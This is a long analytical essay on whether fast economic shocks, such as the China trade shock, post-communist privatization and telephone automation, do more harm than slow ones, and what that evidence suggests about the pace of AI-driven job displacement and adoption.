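exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × rise in Chinese imports, as a percentage of US purchases)

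Suppose Chinese furniture imports rise by 20% of what Americans spend on furniture. A town with a fifth of its workers in furniture has an exposure of 4 points, and a town with a twentieth has an exposure of 1 point.

Imports of Chinese furniture could also rise because Americans are buying more furniture of every kind, which would help local factories and hide the harm from competition. To avoid this problem, Autor and colleagues use the growth in Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to predict the growth in Chinese imports to the United States. If Chinese furniture is selling better in all these countries, the likely cause is a change in China. They then compare changes in employment between more and less exposed zones, allowing for differences in schooling, age, the share of routine work and the overall importance of manufacturing.

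Earlier decline doesn't seem to explain why the places most exposed to the imports of the 1990s did worse. Autor and colleagues found that, before the imports hit, these places had if anything been gaining factory jobs slightly faster than others. A limitation that is harder to remove is that the method measures how much worse exposed places did than other places, but not how many jobs the whole country lost.

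### Places recovered, but most displaced workers did not

By 2007, each point of exposure (per decade) had lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by 1.45 points. The loss reached 1.90 points by 2015 and was still 1.79 in 2019, although Chinese imports had leveled off around 2010. Average exposure was 0.89 points, which implies imports lowered this share by about 1.6 points out of a total fall of 2.7. A second set of data gives a slightly smaller effect, and the midpoint of the two estimates is 55% of the total fall.

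Other local industries did not make up for the lost jobs. About 86% of the fall in factory employment showed up as a fall in the share of people with any job. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. Government payments rose a little, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, which people receive when they retire or a disability keeps them from working.

News reports sometimes turn these comparisons into national totals. Rogelberg (2026), in *'The gains will be substantial'*, attributes 59.3% of all US manufacturing job losses from 2001 to 2019 to China. That figure is the higher of the two estimates for the average place, and the comparison behind it cannot give a national total. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), estimate that the China shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million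 US factory jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in those years.

The 2021 study tracked places, so it could not show whether the people without work in 2019 were the ones who had lost their jobs to imports. In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues followed individual workers through government earnings records from 2000 to 2019. They found that by 2013, new jobs outside manufacturing had replaced all the factory jobs that exposed places had lost to imports, and from then on employment grew faster in those places than elsewhere. But the share of people there with a job stayed low because the population grew even faster.

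Most of the new jobs went to young adults and to immigrants working in America for the first time. Many of these jobs were in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools, and about two-thirds of the growth was in jobs in the bottom third of the pay scale. Few of the existing factory workers changed industry. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with smaller raises than similar workers elsewhere, while some stopped working. They also became less likely to move away, though economists had expected the opposite. Young people not entering manufacturing, rather than older workers leaving it, accounted for 56% of the long decline in factory employment.

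### Why a bigger shock was also a faster one

The two furniture towns in the example face Chinese competition over the same years, so the town with 4 points of exposure has to absorb four times as much as the other, both in total and each year. If it does worse, the cause could be how much work it lost or how quickly. The same is true of every comparison in the 2021 study. Autor and colleagues state exposure in points per decade, but the period is the same for every place, so the figure is the size of the shock divided by a constant and doesn't measure speed separately.

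To isolate speed, a researcher would need two similar towns with the same total exposure to Chinese imports, one exposed over six years and the other over twenty-four. The closest comparison in the data would be between places hit mainly in the 1990s, when imports rose slowly, and places hit mainly after 2000, but largely the same places were hit in both periods. When Autor and colleagues included both decades in one calculation, the estimates became too imprecise to use, and they concluded that they could not distinguish the effects of the later imports from a delayed adjustment to the earlier ones.

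They also fit a straight line, in which the fourth point of exposure does as much harm as the first, so their results cannot show whether each additional point did more harm than the last.

In the backlog model, if people clear a tenth of the backlog each year, about 60% of what was left in 2010 would have been gone by 2019. Exposed places recovered much less than that. Perhaps people adapt very slowly, or perhaps much of the loss was a lasting result of the new economy, which a slower change would only have postponed.

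If people adapt slowly enough, a modest delay does little good. At Lehr and Restrepo's reallocation rate of 1.8% a year, if imports displace 100 workers evenly over ten years, the number still waiting to adapt peaks at about 92. Spreading the same displacement over twenty years lowers the peak to 84, and spreading it over forty lowers it to 71. Someone who blames the speed of the China shock therefore needs to say how much longer it should have taken, which may be several decades.

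Autor and colleagues think that timing mattered. They argue that workers' losses lasted longer because they lost their jobs during a local recession, when their neighbors were losing theirs too. Some people argue that robots or competition from other low-wage countries would have closed the factories anyway, but Autor and colleagues reply that this overlooks "how concentrated the China trade shock was in place and time". Their argument implies that the same closures would have done less harm if they had been more spread out, but the study does not test this.

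Research on recessions gives some support to this idea. Bertrand, in *Comments and Discussion*, a response to the 2021 study, cites work by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter on people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs. They lose about a seventh of the income they would otherwise have had over the next twenty years if unemployment is below 6% at the time, and twice as much if it is above 8%. Levy Yeyati's model treats being out of work alongside many other people as harmful. But in a recession credit is also tight and customers are spending less, so the extra loss need not come from the number of people looking for work at once.

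### Other explanations for the damage

The China shock was unusual in several ways besides its speed, and each could account for some of the harm.

The China shock was concentrated in a few industries and places. According to *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy research organization, 82% of American workers were in industries with no measured exposure between 1991 and 2007, while about 5%, or 6 million people, were in industries with severe exposure. The ten most exposed commuting zones had on average 5.8 times the exposure of a typical one. EIG notes that Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and closures even when there is no recession. If the jobs lost to China had been spread evenly across the country, they would have added little to that number.

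David Autor, the MIT economist who co-wrote the China shock studies, makes a similar point about office work. In a January 2026 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, he notes that the United States has lost millions of clerical jobs over the past few decades, yet nobody talks about a "great clerical shock", partly because no city depended on clerical work. But the decline was also slow, so it is equally good evidence that slower change does less harm.

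Schooling made a large difference. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5% of zones. In North Hickory, 43% of workers were in manufacturing in 2000 and only 16% of working-age people had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh-Cary, the figures were 17% and 34%. Autor and colleagues split all zones by education and found that in those with fewer graduates, each point of exposure lowered the overall employment rate by about 2.5 points by 2019. In zones with more graduates, the employment rate eventually rose, mainly because people moved away.

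Both groups of places faced the imports in the same years, so speed alone was not enough to do lasting harm to employment. Speed could still have mattered where places adapted slowly, since imports could rise too fast for a place like North Hickory to handle but not for a place like Raleigh-Cary.

Individual workers differed in the same way. EIG cites research on workers in exposed industries over 16 years. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, the lowest-paid third lost earnings worth about 1.2 years of their starting pay. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing, because they tended to find other jobs before the mass layoffs.

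Some towns lost a whole industry at once. When a furniture factory closes, the sawmill and the screw supplier lose their best customer, and because suppliers tend to be nearby, the same area suffers those losses too. Autor and colleagues find that employment fell mainly in zones that depended on a few industries, although for most years the difference from other zones is too uncertain to rely on. Speed may be part of the explanation, because a town that loses its main industry over forty years might attract another before its suppliers and skilled workers have gone. But nobody has shown that this would have happened in the places hurt by Chinese imports.

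The government also did little for people who lost their jobs. Bertrand notes that in the 2000s Congress capped spending on training for workers displaced by trade at $220 million a year, which she calculates was less than $1,700 per newly eligible worker in 2007. In 2017 the United States spent 0.1% of national income on programs to help people find or prepare for work, compared with an average of 0.65% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 1.96% in Denmark. The evidence that such programs work is mixed.

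Other countries faced the same surge in Chinese imports at about the same time, with different results. According to Autor and colleagues, Germany and Switzerland lost fewer factory jobs because they were also selling much more to China. In Japan, places that specialized in industries with large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, since many of the imports were parts that Japanese firms used. A fast rise in imports therefore does not necessarily destroy many jobs on balance. But these countries had a smaller net shock, so their experience doesn't show what a slower shock of the same size would have done.

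### Coal and the Great Recession

Autor and colleagues compare the China shock with two other shocks to local labor markets, the decline of coal and the Great Recession. Employment in the American coal industry fell from about 264,000 in 1979 to 151,000 in 1990 and 80,000 in 2000. The Great Recession was much quicker, and most of its job losses came between 2006 and 2009.

| | Main period | Employment in exposed places | Population |
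|---|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | 2006–2009 | Fell sharply. More than two-thirds of the effect had gone by 2016, but recovery then stalled | Little change at first, then faster growth |
| China shock | 2000–2010 | Still low in 2019 | Small fall, mostly among immigrants and younger adults |
| Decline of coal | 1980–2000 | Still low in 2006. Later estimates are also negative but imprecise | Fell clearly only after more than 25 years |

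The Great Recession was the fastest of the three shocks, but it had the strongest recovery. Coal declined over twenty years, and coal areas were still left with fewer people in work. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the speed argument. If speed were the main reason for lasting damage, the Great Recession should have done the most and coal's decline the least.

The comparison is not a clean test, though, because the three shocks differed in kind. After a recession, customers come back and many of the same firms start hiring again, whereas the coal and furniture jobs were gone for good. Coal's decline was also hard on its workers. The industry shed about 70% of them in 21 years, and many mining areas had few other employers nearby. The comparison suggests that twenty years is not long enough to save a place that depends on one shrinking industry, but it doesn't rule out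 that a decline over twenty years does less harm than one over ten.

The sizes of the two shocks are also hard to compare. The coal shock's average effect on local employment was tiny compared with the China shock's, but nearly two-thirds of commuting zones had no coal jobs to lose. Autor and colleagues also measure the China shock in imports and the coal shock in expected job losses, so their results do not show which did more harm per job lost.

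### What the critics say

Bertrand questions how closely job losses followed imports. Chinese imports rose smoothly through the 2000s, but the United States lost factory jobs in two bursts, around the recession at the start of the decade and during the Great Recession. Between 2003 and the start of the Great Recession, the number of factory workers hardly changed. This suggests that recessions strongly influenced how fast jobs were lost. Displaced workers may also have struggled for so long partly because the housing crash left many of them unable to sell their homes and move.

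By 2007, exposed places had seen an estimated 80% or so of their eventual loss of factory employment relative to other places, so the Great Recession cannot have caused most of it. The recession could still explain why so few people found other work afterward, because local recoveries that might have begun around 2008 faced the worst job market in decades.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues dispute the claim that other industries failed to replace the lost jobs. Their 2019 paper, which Autor and colleagues discuss, found that places with more Chinese competition also gained more jobs outside manufacturing. In 2021, Autor and colleagues did not find this for the country as a whole, but they agreed that places with many graduates more than made up for their losses. *Places versus people* moves closer to Bloom's position, because it finds that jobs outside manufacturing did eventually replace the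 lost ones.

But jobs can move from one industry to another without the workers moving too. In their 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues cite research showing that 40% of the shift out of manufacturing took place inside firms, which cut production work in one location and added other work elsewhere. A company might adapt by closing a plant in a small southern town and hiring designers and marketing staff in a big city, without the plant's workers moving into the new jobs.

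Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro modeled the whole economy to estimate the effects that comparing places leaves out. They estimated that trade with China made the average American about 0.2% better off, and that workers had largely finished moving to new industries and regions thirteen years after the shock began. If that is right, a slower shock would have spared people a fairly short period of disruption.

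In reply, Autor and colleagues point to how unequal the outcomes were. A similar model in which workers cannot change region predicts a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points in the effect on local incomes. They estimate 1.22 points, about four times as much. They accept that the country gained overall, but if trade raised everyone's real income by 0.22%, 223 zones with about a third of the population still ended up worse off. If the gain from lower prices was 1.25%, a more generous estimate, 82 zones with 6% of the population were worse off.

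The larger the overall gain, the more people would have lost by delaying it. The average person would have lost little from delaying a gain of 0.2%, and about six times as much from delaying one of 1.25%. Neither figure measures how much a delay would have helped the people in North Hickory.

### What carries over to AI

Autor believes speed matters for AI. In the January 2026 interview, he says that even a change for the better "is always costly unless it happens quite slowly", because changes in occupation usually happen between generations. Few production workers retrain as graphic artists in mid-career, because the new job takes years of education, but their children can choose a different field from the start.

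This argument for going slowly is more specific than the general claim that change is disruptive. If an occupation has 100,000 workers spread evenly across forty-year careers, 2,500 retire each year. If AI removes half the jobs over twenty years, employers can make the cuts by not replacing retirees, without laying anyone off. If it removes the same 50,000 jobs over five years, only 12,500 people retire in that time, and another 37,500 lose their jobs.

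In this model, speed changes the total harm even if the harm from each layoff doesn't depend on how many others there are. The result differs from that of the backlog model because the young adjust before they enter the occupation, whereas people in the backlog model start to adjust only after the change has reached them. The China shock evidence fits this model fairly well, because much of the decline came from young people staying out of manufacturing. But it also shows the limits of relying on retirement, since many older workers kept factory jobs to the end of their careers and still lost out on pay. A slower decline might not have prevented that.

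Autor does not expect AI to repeat the China shock. In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, he tells Gardels that both involve "a big change that can happen quickly", but expects AI to differ in three ways: its effects will be spread across the country, it will change jobs and tasks without wiping out whole industries, and it will make many firms more productive, whereas Chinese competition only hurt them.

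The first two differences should make AI less harmful at any given speed, but the third could make AI spread faster. American furniture makers had good reason to resist Chinese competition, while a firm that can use AI to do the same work with fewer people will want to adopt it as soon as it can. Autor warns that what is good for these businesses may not be good for their workers.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is following the pattern of the China shock, and he regards this as good news. Rogelberg reports that Slok believes cheap Chinese parts helped American firms grow and hire, and that AI will likewise create more jobs than it destroys. Even if he is right about the total, the workers who lose their jobs may not get the new ones. After the China shock, employment recovered in exposed places, but the jobs went mostly to people other than those who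 had lost work.

EIG expects AI to do less damage than the China shock did. It looks at workers in occupations where AI could at least halve the time needed for a large share of their tasks. Its broadest definition requires half of a worker's tasks to qualify and covers 27% of the workforce. Most of these workers have a bachelor's degree, and 43% are in the top third of earners, compared with about a third of the workers most exposed to Chinese imports. The ten most exposed commuting zones have only 1.2 times the average exposure. These are the sorts of people and places that coped best with Chinese imports. But human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 rated the tasks, so the ratings may leave out work that later systems can do.

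Almost all of this evidence is about how well people can adapt rather than how fast they will have to. Graduates may find new work twice as quickly as factory workers did, but if AI displaces them four times as fast, the backlog could still be larger. EIG acknowledges that it could be wrong if AI arrives much faster than Chinese imports did, since replacing someone who works on a laptop might take little more than installing an AI agent. It could also be wrong if AI displaces far more people than expected.

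EIG thinks a shock that is both fast and large is unlikely, for two reasons. The first is that replacing millions of workers would take a great deal of computing hardware, and data centers are slow to build. This does limit adoption, but the size of the limit depends on how much computing it takes to replace each worker, which EIG does not estimate.

Its second reason is that the government could offset a large national shock more easily than a local one. The Federal Reserve can't cut interest rates for North Hickory alone, but it can cut them for the whole country if unemployment rises everywhere. EIG also expects AI to bring rapid economic growth, which would raise demand for other kinds of work. Rate cuts and growth would help keep people spending and firms hiring, but they wouldn't train a mid-career translator for a different profession, which is the part of the adjustment that Autor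 thinks takes a generation.

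## Do other historical episodes separate speed from size?

Trade agreements seem to offer a fair test of speed, because a single treaty often removes some tariffs on its first day and others in equal steps over five, ten or fifteen years. Nearly all the tariffs end at zero, and everyone can read the timetable in advance, so the cuts are less of a surprise. If speed matters, workers whose industries lost their tariffs at once should have fared worse than those whose industries lost them gradually.

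### Tariffs that fell at once and tariffs that fell over ten years

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect in 1994. Besedes, Kohl and Lake (2018), in *Phase Out Tariffs, Phase In Trade?*, found that 51% of products in the US tariff schedule were in the category for immediate tariff removal and 8.5% were in the main category for removal over ten years. But 47% of products could already enter from Mexico duty-free under an older program for developing countries, so only about 11% of products had a US tariff on Mexican goods that disappeared at once.

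Governments also did not choose the timetables at random. Kowalczyk and Davis (1996), in *Tariff Phase-Outs*, found that long phase-outs on Mexican goods tended to go to US industries with high tariffs and to those with little two-way trade with Mexico in similar products. In earlier worldwide trade rounds, American industries with high tariffs had also tended to get more time or escape the cuts. Losing a 20% tariff is a bigger change than losing a 2% tariff, so the industries with slow timetables also tended to face larger changes. If their workers did worse, a researcher who ignored this difference would blame the slow timetable, even if it had helped them.

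It is not clear that slow tariff cuts produce slow growth in imports. In *The Effect of Phase-In Tariffs on Import Growth*, Dong and Jestrab (2022) examined the 12 agreements that the United States signed after NAFTA. They used products that were already duty-free as a baseline and adjusted for trends in imports from countries outside the agreements. After a phased cut, imports averaged about 14% above the baseline, and the gap grew gradually to about 47% in the thirteenth year. After an immediate cut, imports did not jump and averaged about 9% below the baseline. Both averages became too uncertain to distinguish from zero when they included products that the United States did not import in some years. They also report that the published version of the NAFTA study found much the same pattern of import growth whether tariffs fell at once or over five to ten years.

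Dong and Jestrab conclude that a long phase-in may not protect domestic industries in the short run. This goes a little further than their average results, which show imports of the phased products building up gradually. Surprisingly, imports did not jump after immediate cuts, perhaps because importers need years to find new suppliers whatever the tariff is. But if imports grow at a similar pace under both timetables, the workers who compete with them face change at a similar speed, and comparing them cannot isolate the effect of speed. These studies also measure only imports, not jobs or pay.

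### Privatization and deaths after communism

Some of the worst damage people have blamed on speed followed the collapse of communism. In Russia, the rate of premature death among men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. The rate had fallen abruptly in the mid-1980s, during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, and was already rising again by the end of that decade. Governments across the region privatized state-owned companies in the 1990s, and some did so much faster than others.

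Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They defined mass privatization as transferring at least a quarter of large state companies to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to company insiders. Death rates were 12.8% higher under such programs (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%). Male unemployment rose by 56%, which they thought might partly explain the higher death rates. In countries where more than 45% of the population belonged to a social organization, the estimated rise in death rates was only 3.4% and could have been due to chance.

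This definition combines speed with scale and method. It would exclude a country that privatized very little, as well as one that quickly sold its companies to outside investors. So the result would not have isolated the effect of speed even if it were solid, and economists soon disputed it.

The original study found the association only in the former Soviet Union, so Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, reexamined those countries. They corrected the measure of mass privatization to match its published description, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and accounted for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the association, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and the long-term trends included, privatization appeared to reduce deaths. They also compared regions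 within Russia in a working paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), and found no evidence that privatization had raised mortality in the early 1990s. They found little support for the idea that privatization raised mortality by increasing unemployment. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, reexamined the same data and concluded that the claim "does not stand up to closer scrutiny".

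Defenders of the claim can cite *Cross-Country Evidence on the Social Determinants of the Post-Socialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Irdam and King, 2018), a review of 39 studies. Five of the studies tested the effect of rapid privatization, and four of those linked it to more deaths. But counting studies gives weak ones as much weight as strong ones, and it does not answer the specific objections. King was also an author of the 2009 study.

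### Twenty Russian towns

Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, came much closer to a fair comparison. They studied Russian towns that depended on one large company. In ten of the towns, the company had transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two consecutive years between 1992 and 1998. In the other ten, the company had never transferred as much as half of its shares within two years. They paired fast towns with slow ones that had looked similar before the reforms on population, income, health care, pollution, death rate and several other measures.

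In 2014 and 2015, interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and first husbands or partners, including when any of them had died. This gave usable histories for about 12,000 men, of whom 1,190 died between 1992 and 1998. After allowing for age, education, occupation, drinking, smoking and other individual differences, men in the fast towns were 13% more likely to die in those years. The confidence interval runs from 1% to 26%, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to twice the estimate. The estimates for women were similar in size but less certain, because far fewer women died.

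Two checks make the result more believable. Men in the two groups of towns died at similar rates between 1985 and 1991, before the companies changed hands. Among relatives who lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s, those with family in fast towns were no more likely to die than those with family in slow ones. If an unhealthy local culture or interviewees' tendency to exaggerate explained the result, one of these comparisons would probably have shown a difference.

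The main doubt is whether the slow towns went through the same change in the end. A company that sold 40% of its shares in 1993 and left the rest with the state for good would count as slow, although it had also privatized less. If slow privatization had only postponed the harm, death rates in the slow towns should eventually have caught up, but from 1999 to 2006 men in the fast towns were still dying at a rate about 15% higher. This could mean that the fast sales did lasting damage that slower ones avoided, or that the slow towns never had as much to adapt to.

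It is also unclear how a fast sale would have killed people. Stuckler and colleagues favored unemployment as the explanation, but about 13% of the men were out of work during the 1990s in both the fast and the slow towns. Another possible cause is that the companies stopped providing housing, clinics and day care. Town councils took over these services but, as Azarova and colleagues note, lacked the money to run them properly. A slower sale would have given the councils more time, but not necessarily more money.

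Alcohol is another obvious possible explanation for the extra deaths. Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues (2024), in *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns*, used the same survey, with ten more towns, to study the drinking of homemade alcohol, unregistered alcohol and products such as aftershave. In towns with several industries, men had more than three times the odds of regularly drinking homemade alcohol if privatization was fast rather than slow, but that comparison uses only a handful of towns. In single-industry towns, which supplied the evidence on deaths, drinking homemade alcohol was if anything more common where privatization was slow, so it does not explain the extra deaths.

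Stuckler, King and McKee all helped write the 2017 study, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. In *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023), they and Scheiring look for the cause in the loss of industry itself. The harm could then have come from how fast the factories closed, but it could equally have come from how many closed. The twenty towns are modest evidence that speed did harm of its own, and a similar study that recorded how much each company eventually sold would be much stronger evidence.

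### Telephone operators

Operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the American telephone company. Most were young women. Mechanical switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, 2021). Automation was slow across the country as a whole, but it came suddenly to the operators in any one city, when the company switched their exchange to mechanical switching.

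AT&T mechanized more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940, reaching different cities at different times. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure what happened to young women's work. Most telephone operator jobs disappeared, but the next generation of young women in those cities was no less likely to be employed. Growth in clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs, including some new kinds of job, made up for the loss. But ten years later, women who were already operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

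This fits Autor's view that occupations change mostly between generations. It also shows that a slow national pace does little to protect workers if the change reaches each workplace all at once. An operator whose city switched over in 1925 gained nothing from another city keeping its operators until 1950.

A gradual changeover within each city might have harmed operators less, because the company could have cut jobs by not replacing those who quit. But Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities by when the machines arrived, not by how long the changeover took, so their results cannot show how much difference a gradual one would have made.

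### Japanese imports and Brazilian tariffs

Before the surge in imports from China, the United States had a smaller one from Japan. *Stalled Racial Progress and Japanese Trade in the 1970s and 1980s* (Batistich and Bond, 2019) reports that Japanese goods rose from 1.1% to 3.5% of American spending on manufactures between 1975 and 1986. These imports grew by an average of $8.5 billion a year, while imports from China grew by $14.6 billion a year between 1991 and 2007. Imports from Japan therefore grew a little more than half as fast, and for fewer years, so their total increase was about 40% of the increase from China.

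Batistich and Bond applied the method of the China shock studies to working-age men in 358 local labor markets. After adjusting for differences in the local workforce, they found that Japanese competition had no effect on total manufacturing employment. On its face, this suggests that the United States could handle a slower wave of imports.

But a wave of imports slow enough to leave the total unchanged still caused large losses for the workers with the least schooling, who were disproportionately Black. Each additional $1,000 of Japanese imports per worker lowered the share of Black men with manufacturing jobs by 0.59 percentage points, while white men gained jobs. Factories responded by hiring more engineers and better-educated production workers. In 1970, 60% of Black manufacturing workers had not finished high school, compared with 38% of white ones. Almost all of the Black workers who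 lost their jobs left the labor force instead of finding other work. Batistich and Bond estimate that Japanese imports account for 34% to 44% of the fall in Black men's median earnings relative to white men's from 1970 to 1990.

Speed is only one of several possible reasons the total held up. Japan was already a rich country, and it competed more through better management than through cheap labor, which gave American firms something to copy. The wave also ended in the late 1980s, partly because the United States restricted imports and partly because Japanese companies began building factories there. A fast wave that was equally small and of the same kind might also have left the total unchanged.

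Brazil cut its tariffs in the 1990s, and Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017) followed the effects for twenty years in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*. Earnings and employment in the formal sector (jobs registered with the government) declined for longer in regions whose industries lost more protection. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after twenty years as after ten. They also report in an earlier version, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, that many people in the worst-hit regions were out of work at first and eventually found informal jobs. The working-age population of those regions did not shrink in response.

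This doesn't fit well with the idea that the harm from a fast change comes mainly from a backlog of people waiting to adapt. In the backlog model, harm peaks on the day the change is complete and then dwindles, but in Brazil it kept growing for more than a decade after the tariff cuts. This could happen if, for example, investors stop replacing worn-out machines in the regions that lost protection, so that jobs keep disappearing long after tariffs stop falling. A slower reform would have delayed such a decline but not necessarily made it smaller. Alternatively, the sudden cut may have set off a decline that a gradual one would have avoided. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the regions differed in how much protection they lost, not in how quickly they lost it.

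### Why the same pace is harder on some workers

Comparing Japan's imports with China's, or any two episodes, is fair only if people could adapt about equally fast in both. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) give a reason to doubt this assumption. They studied two periods when new technology raised US demand for certain kinds of work. The first followed the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900, and the second followed the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980. For each occupation, they measured how concentrated its workers were in industries that relied on the new technology, then tracked men's employment and pay.

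After 1900, employment in occupations tied to manufacturing grew quickly compared with other occupations, and older workers moved into them about as readily as younger ones. After 1980, pay in occupations tied to computers rose fast, but employment in them did not outgrow employment in other occupations until after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers.

Adão and colleagues explain the difference by skill specificity, which is how far the skills a new technology needs differ from those people use in the rest of the economy. A laborer in his forties could learn to run a factory machine in 1900, but a truck driver of the same age was unlikely to become a scientist or a manager in 1980. When older workers cannot switch, employers bid up the pay of the few people with the right skills, which attracts young people who are still choosing what to learn. The economy then adjusts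 only as fast as one generation replaces another. In their model, making it much easier for existing workers to switch reduces the welfare lost to slow adjustment by a third.

The finding concerns the adaptation rate rather than the speed of a change, but the adaptation rate affects what speed is too fast. Suppose a change of 100 units arrives over twenty years. If people clear a tenth of the backlog each year, it peaks at 43 units, as in the earlier table. If the backlog clears only as people retire from forty-year careers and are replaced, the adaptation rate is nearer 2.5% a year and the peak is 79. The peak would also be 79 if the change arrived over five years and people cleared a tenth of the backlog each year. A technology that needs very different skills can therefore be as hard to absorb over twenty years as an easier one is over five.

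Slow adaptation can also slow the change, since firms cannot use a technology widely until enough people know how to work with it. Adão and colleagues cite research showing that computers spread more slowly than electricity, although the two fell in price at similar rates. Some past changes may therefore have been slow because they were hard to adapt to. Comparing them with faster changes would make slowness look harmful, even if going faster would have made things worse.

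The study compares only two periods, so skill specificity may not be the whole explanation. It also follows people moving into growing occupations, and people pushed out of shrinking ones may face different obstacles. A displaced clerk, for example, could move to another job that uses a clerk's skills, if one exists, instead of becoming a scientist.

### The count

The table leaves out the study by Adão and colleagues, because it compares how quickly people adapted and not how quickly similar changes arrived.

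| Comparison | What stands in the way of a fair test | Separate effect of speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs cut at once or in steps | The slow group had higher tariffs, imports may not have followed the timetable, and the studies did not measure effects on workers | Cannot tell |
| Privatization across countries | Countries also differed in how much they privatized, how they did it and their earlier trends in deaths | Not supported, since the association disappeared on reanalysis |
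| Privatization across Russian towns | The slow towns may have privatized less in the end | Supported, but weakly |
| Telephone operators | Cities differed in when they automated, not in how long it took | Cannot tell |
| Japanese and Chinese imports | The slower wave was also smaller and of a different kind | Cannot tell |
| Brazil's tariff cuts | Regions differed in the size of the cuts, not in their speed | Cannot tell |

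One comparison out of six supports a separate effect of speed, one does not, and four cannot tell.

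## Is AI changing jobs faster than workers can adjust?

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes blamed unemployment partly on technical efficiency rising "faster than we can deal with the problem of labour absorption". Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, quote him at the start of *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how quickly employers adopt it and how quickly the people who did the work it takes over, or would have done it, find other work. Surveys now measure the use of AI fairly well. How people are adjusting is harder to measure, because many of those affected were never hired and no one records who they are.

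### How quickly people took up generative AI

Most technologies have spread slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for the newer ones. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, reached Americans much sooner. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 39% of working-age Americans were using it in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The paper estimated that the internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the personal computer about the same share after three.

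The comparison is slightly skewed against the computer, because a computer cost a family thousands of dollars, while anyone can open a chatbot account for free. It also counts someone who asks one question a week as a user.

The same team now repeats its survey every quarter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 35% in the second quarter of 2025, then to 45% a year later. If the share follows an S-shaped curve toward 100% at the pace of that last year, it will take about ten years to go from 10% to 90%. That is within the range that Levy Yeyati took from adoption surveys for his model.

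Estimates of AI adoption by firms differ much more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. TechInformed reports that a survey of executives in the same note suggests 78% of the labor force works at firms that have adopted it. Part of the gap arises because the first figure counts a bakery with five employees and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each, while the second counts workers. In Texas, two-thirds of surveyed firms use AI, according to *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026).

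| What the survey counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for anything | 45% (August 2024, revised) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% (third quarter of 2024) | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Managers who use it for their jobs | 50% (second quarter of 2025) | 72% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Surveyed Texas firms that use AI | 40% (2024) | 67% (May 2026) |
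| Share of all work hours that it saves | 1.6% (first quarter of 2025) | 2.2% (first quarter of 2026) |

### Is AI spreading like a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the use of AI spreads far more slowly than its capabilities grow. A company can release a better system in an afternoon, but a hospital has to check it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganize the work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan told *Fortune* that AI will change cognitive work as cranes changed physical work, leaving people to do more of the checking and supervision.

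Data from 2026 support them on how deeply people use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. According to their summary for Equitable Growth, at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations. But fewer than 3% of tasks are ones where more than half of the people who do the task use AI for it, and no task exceeds 70%.

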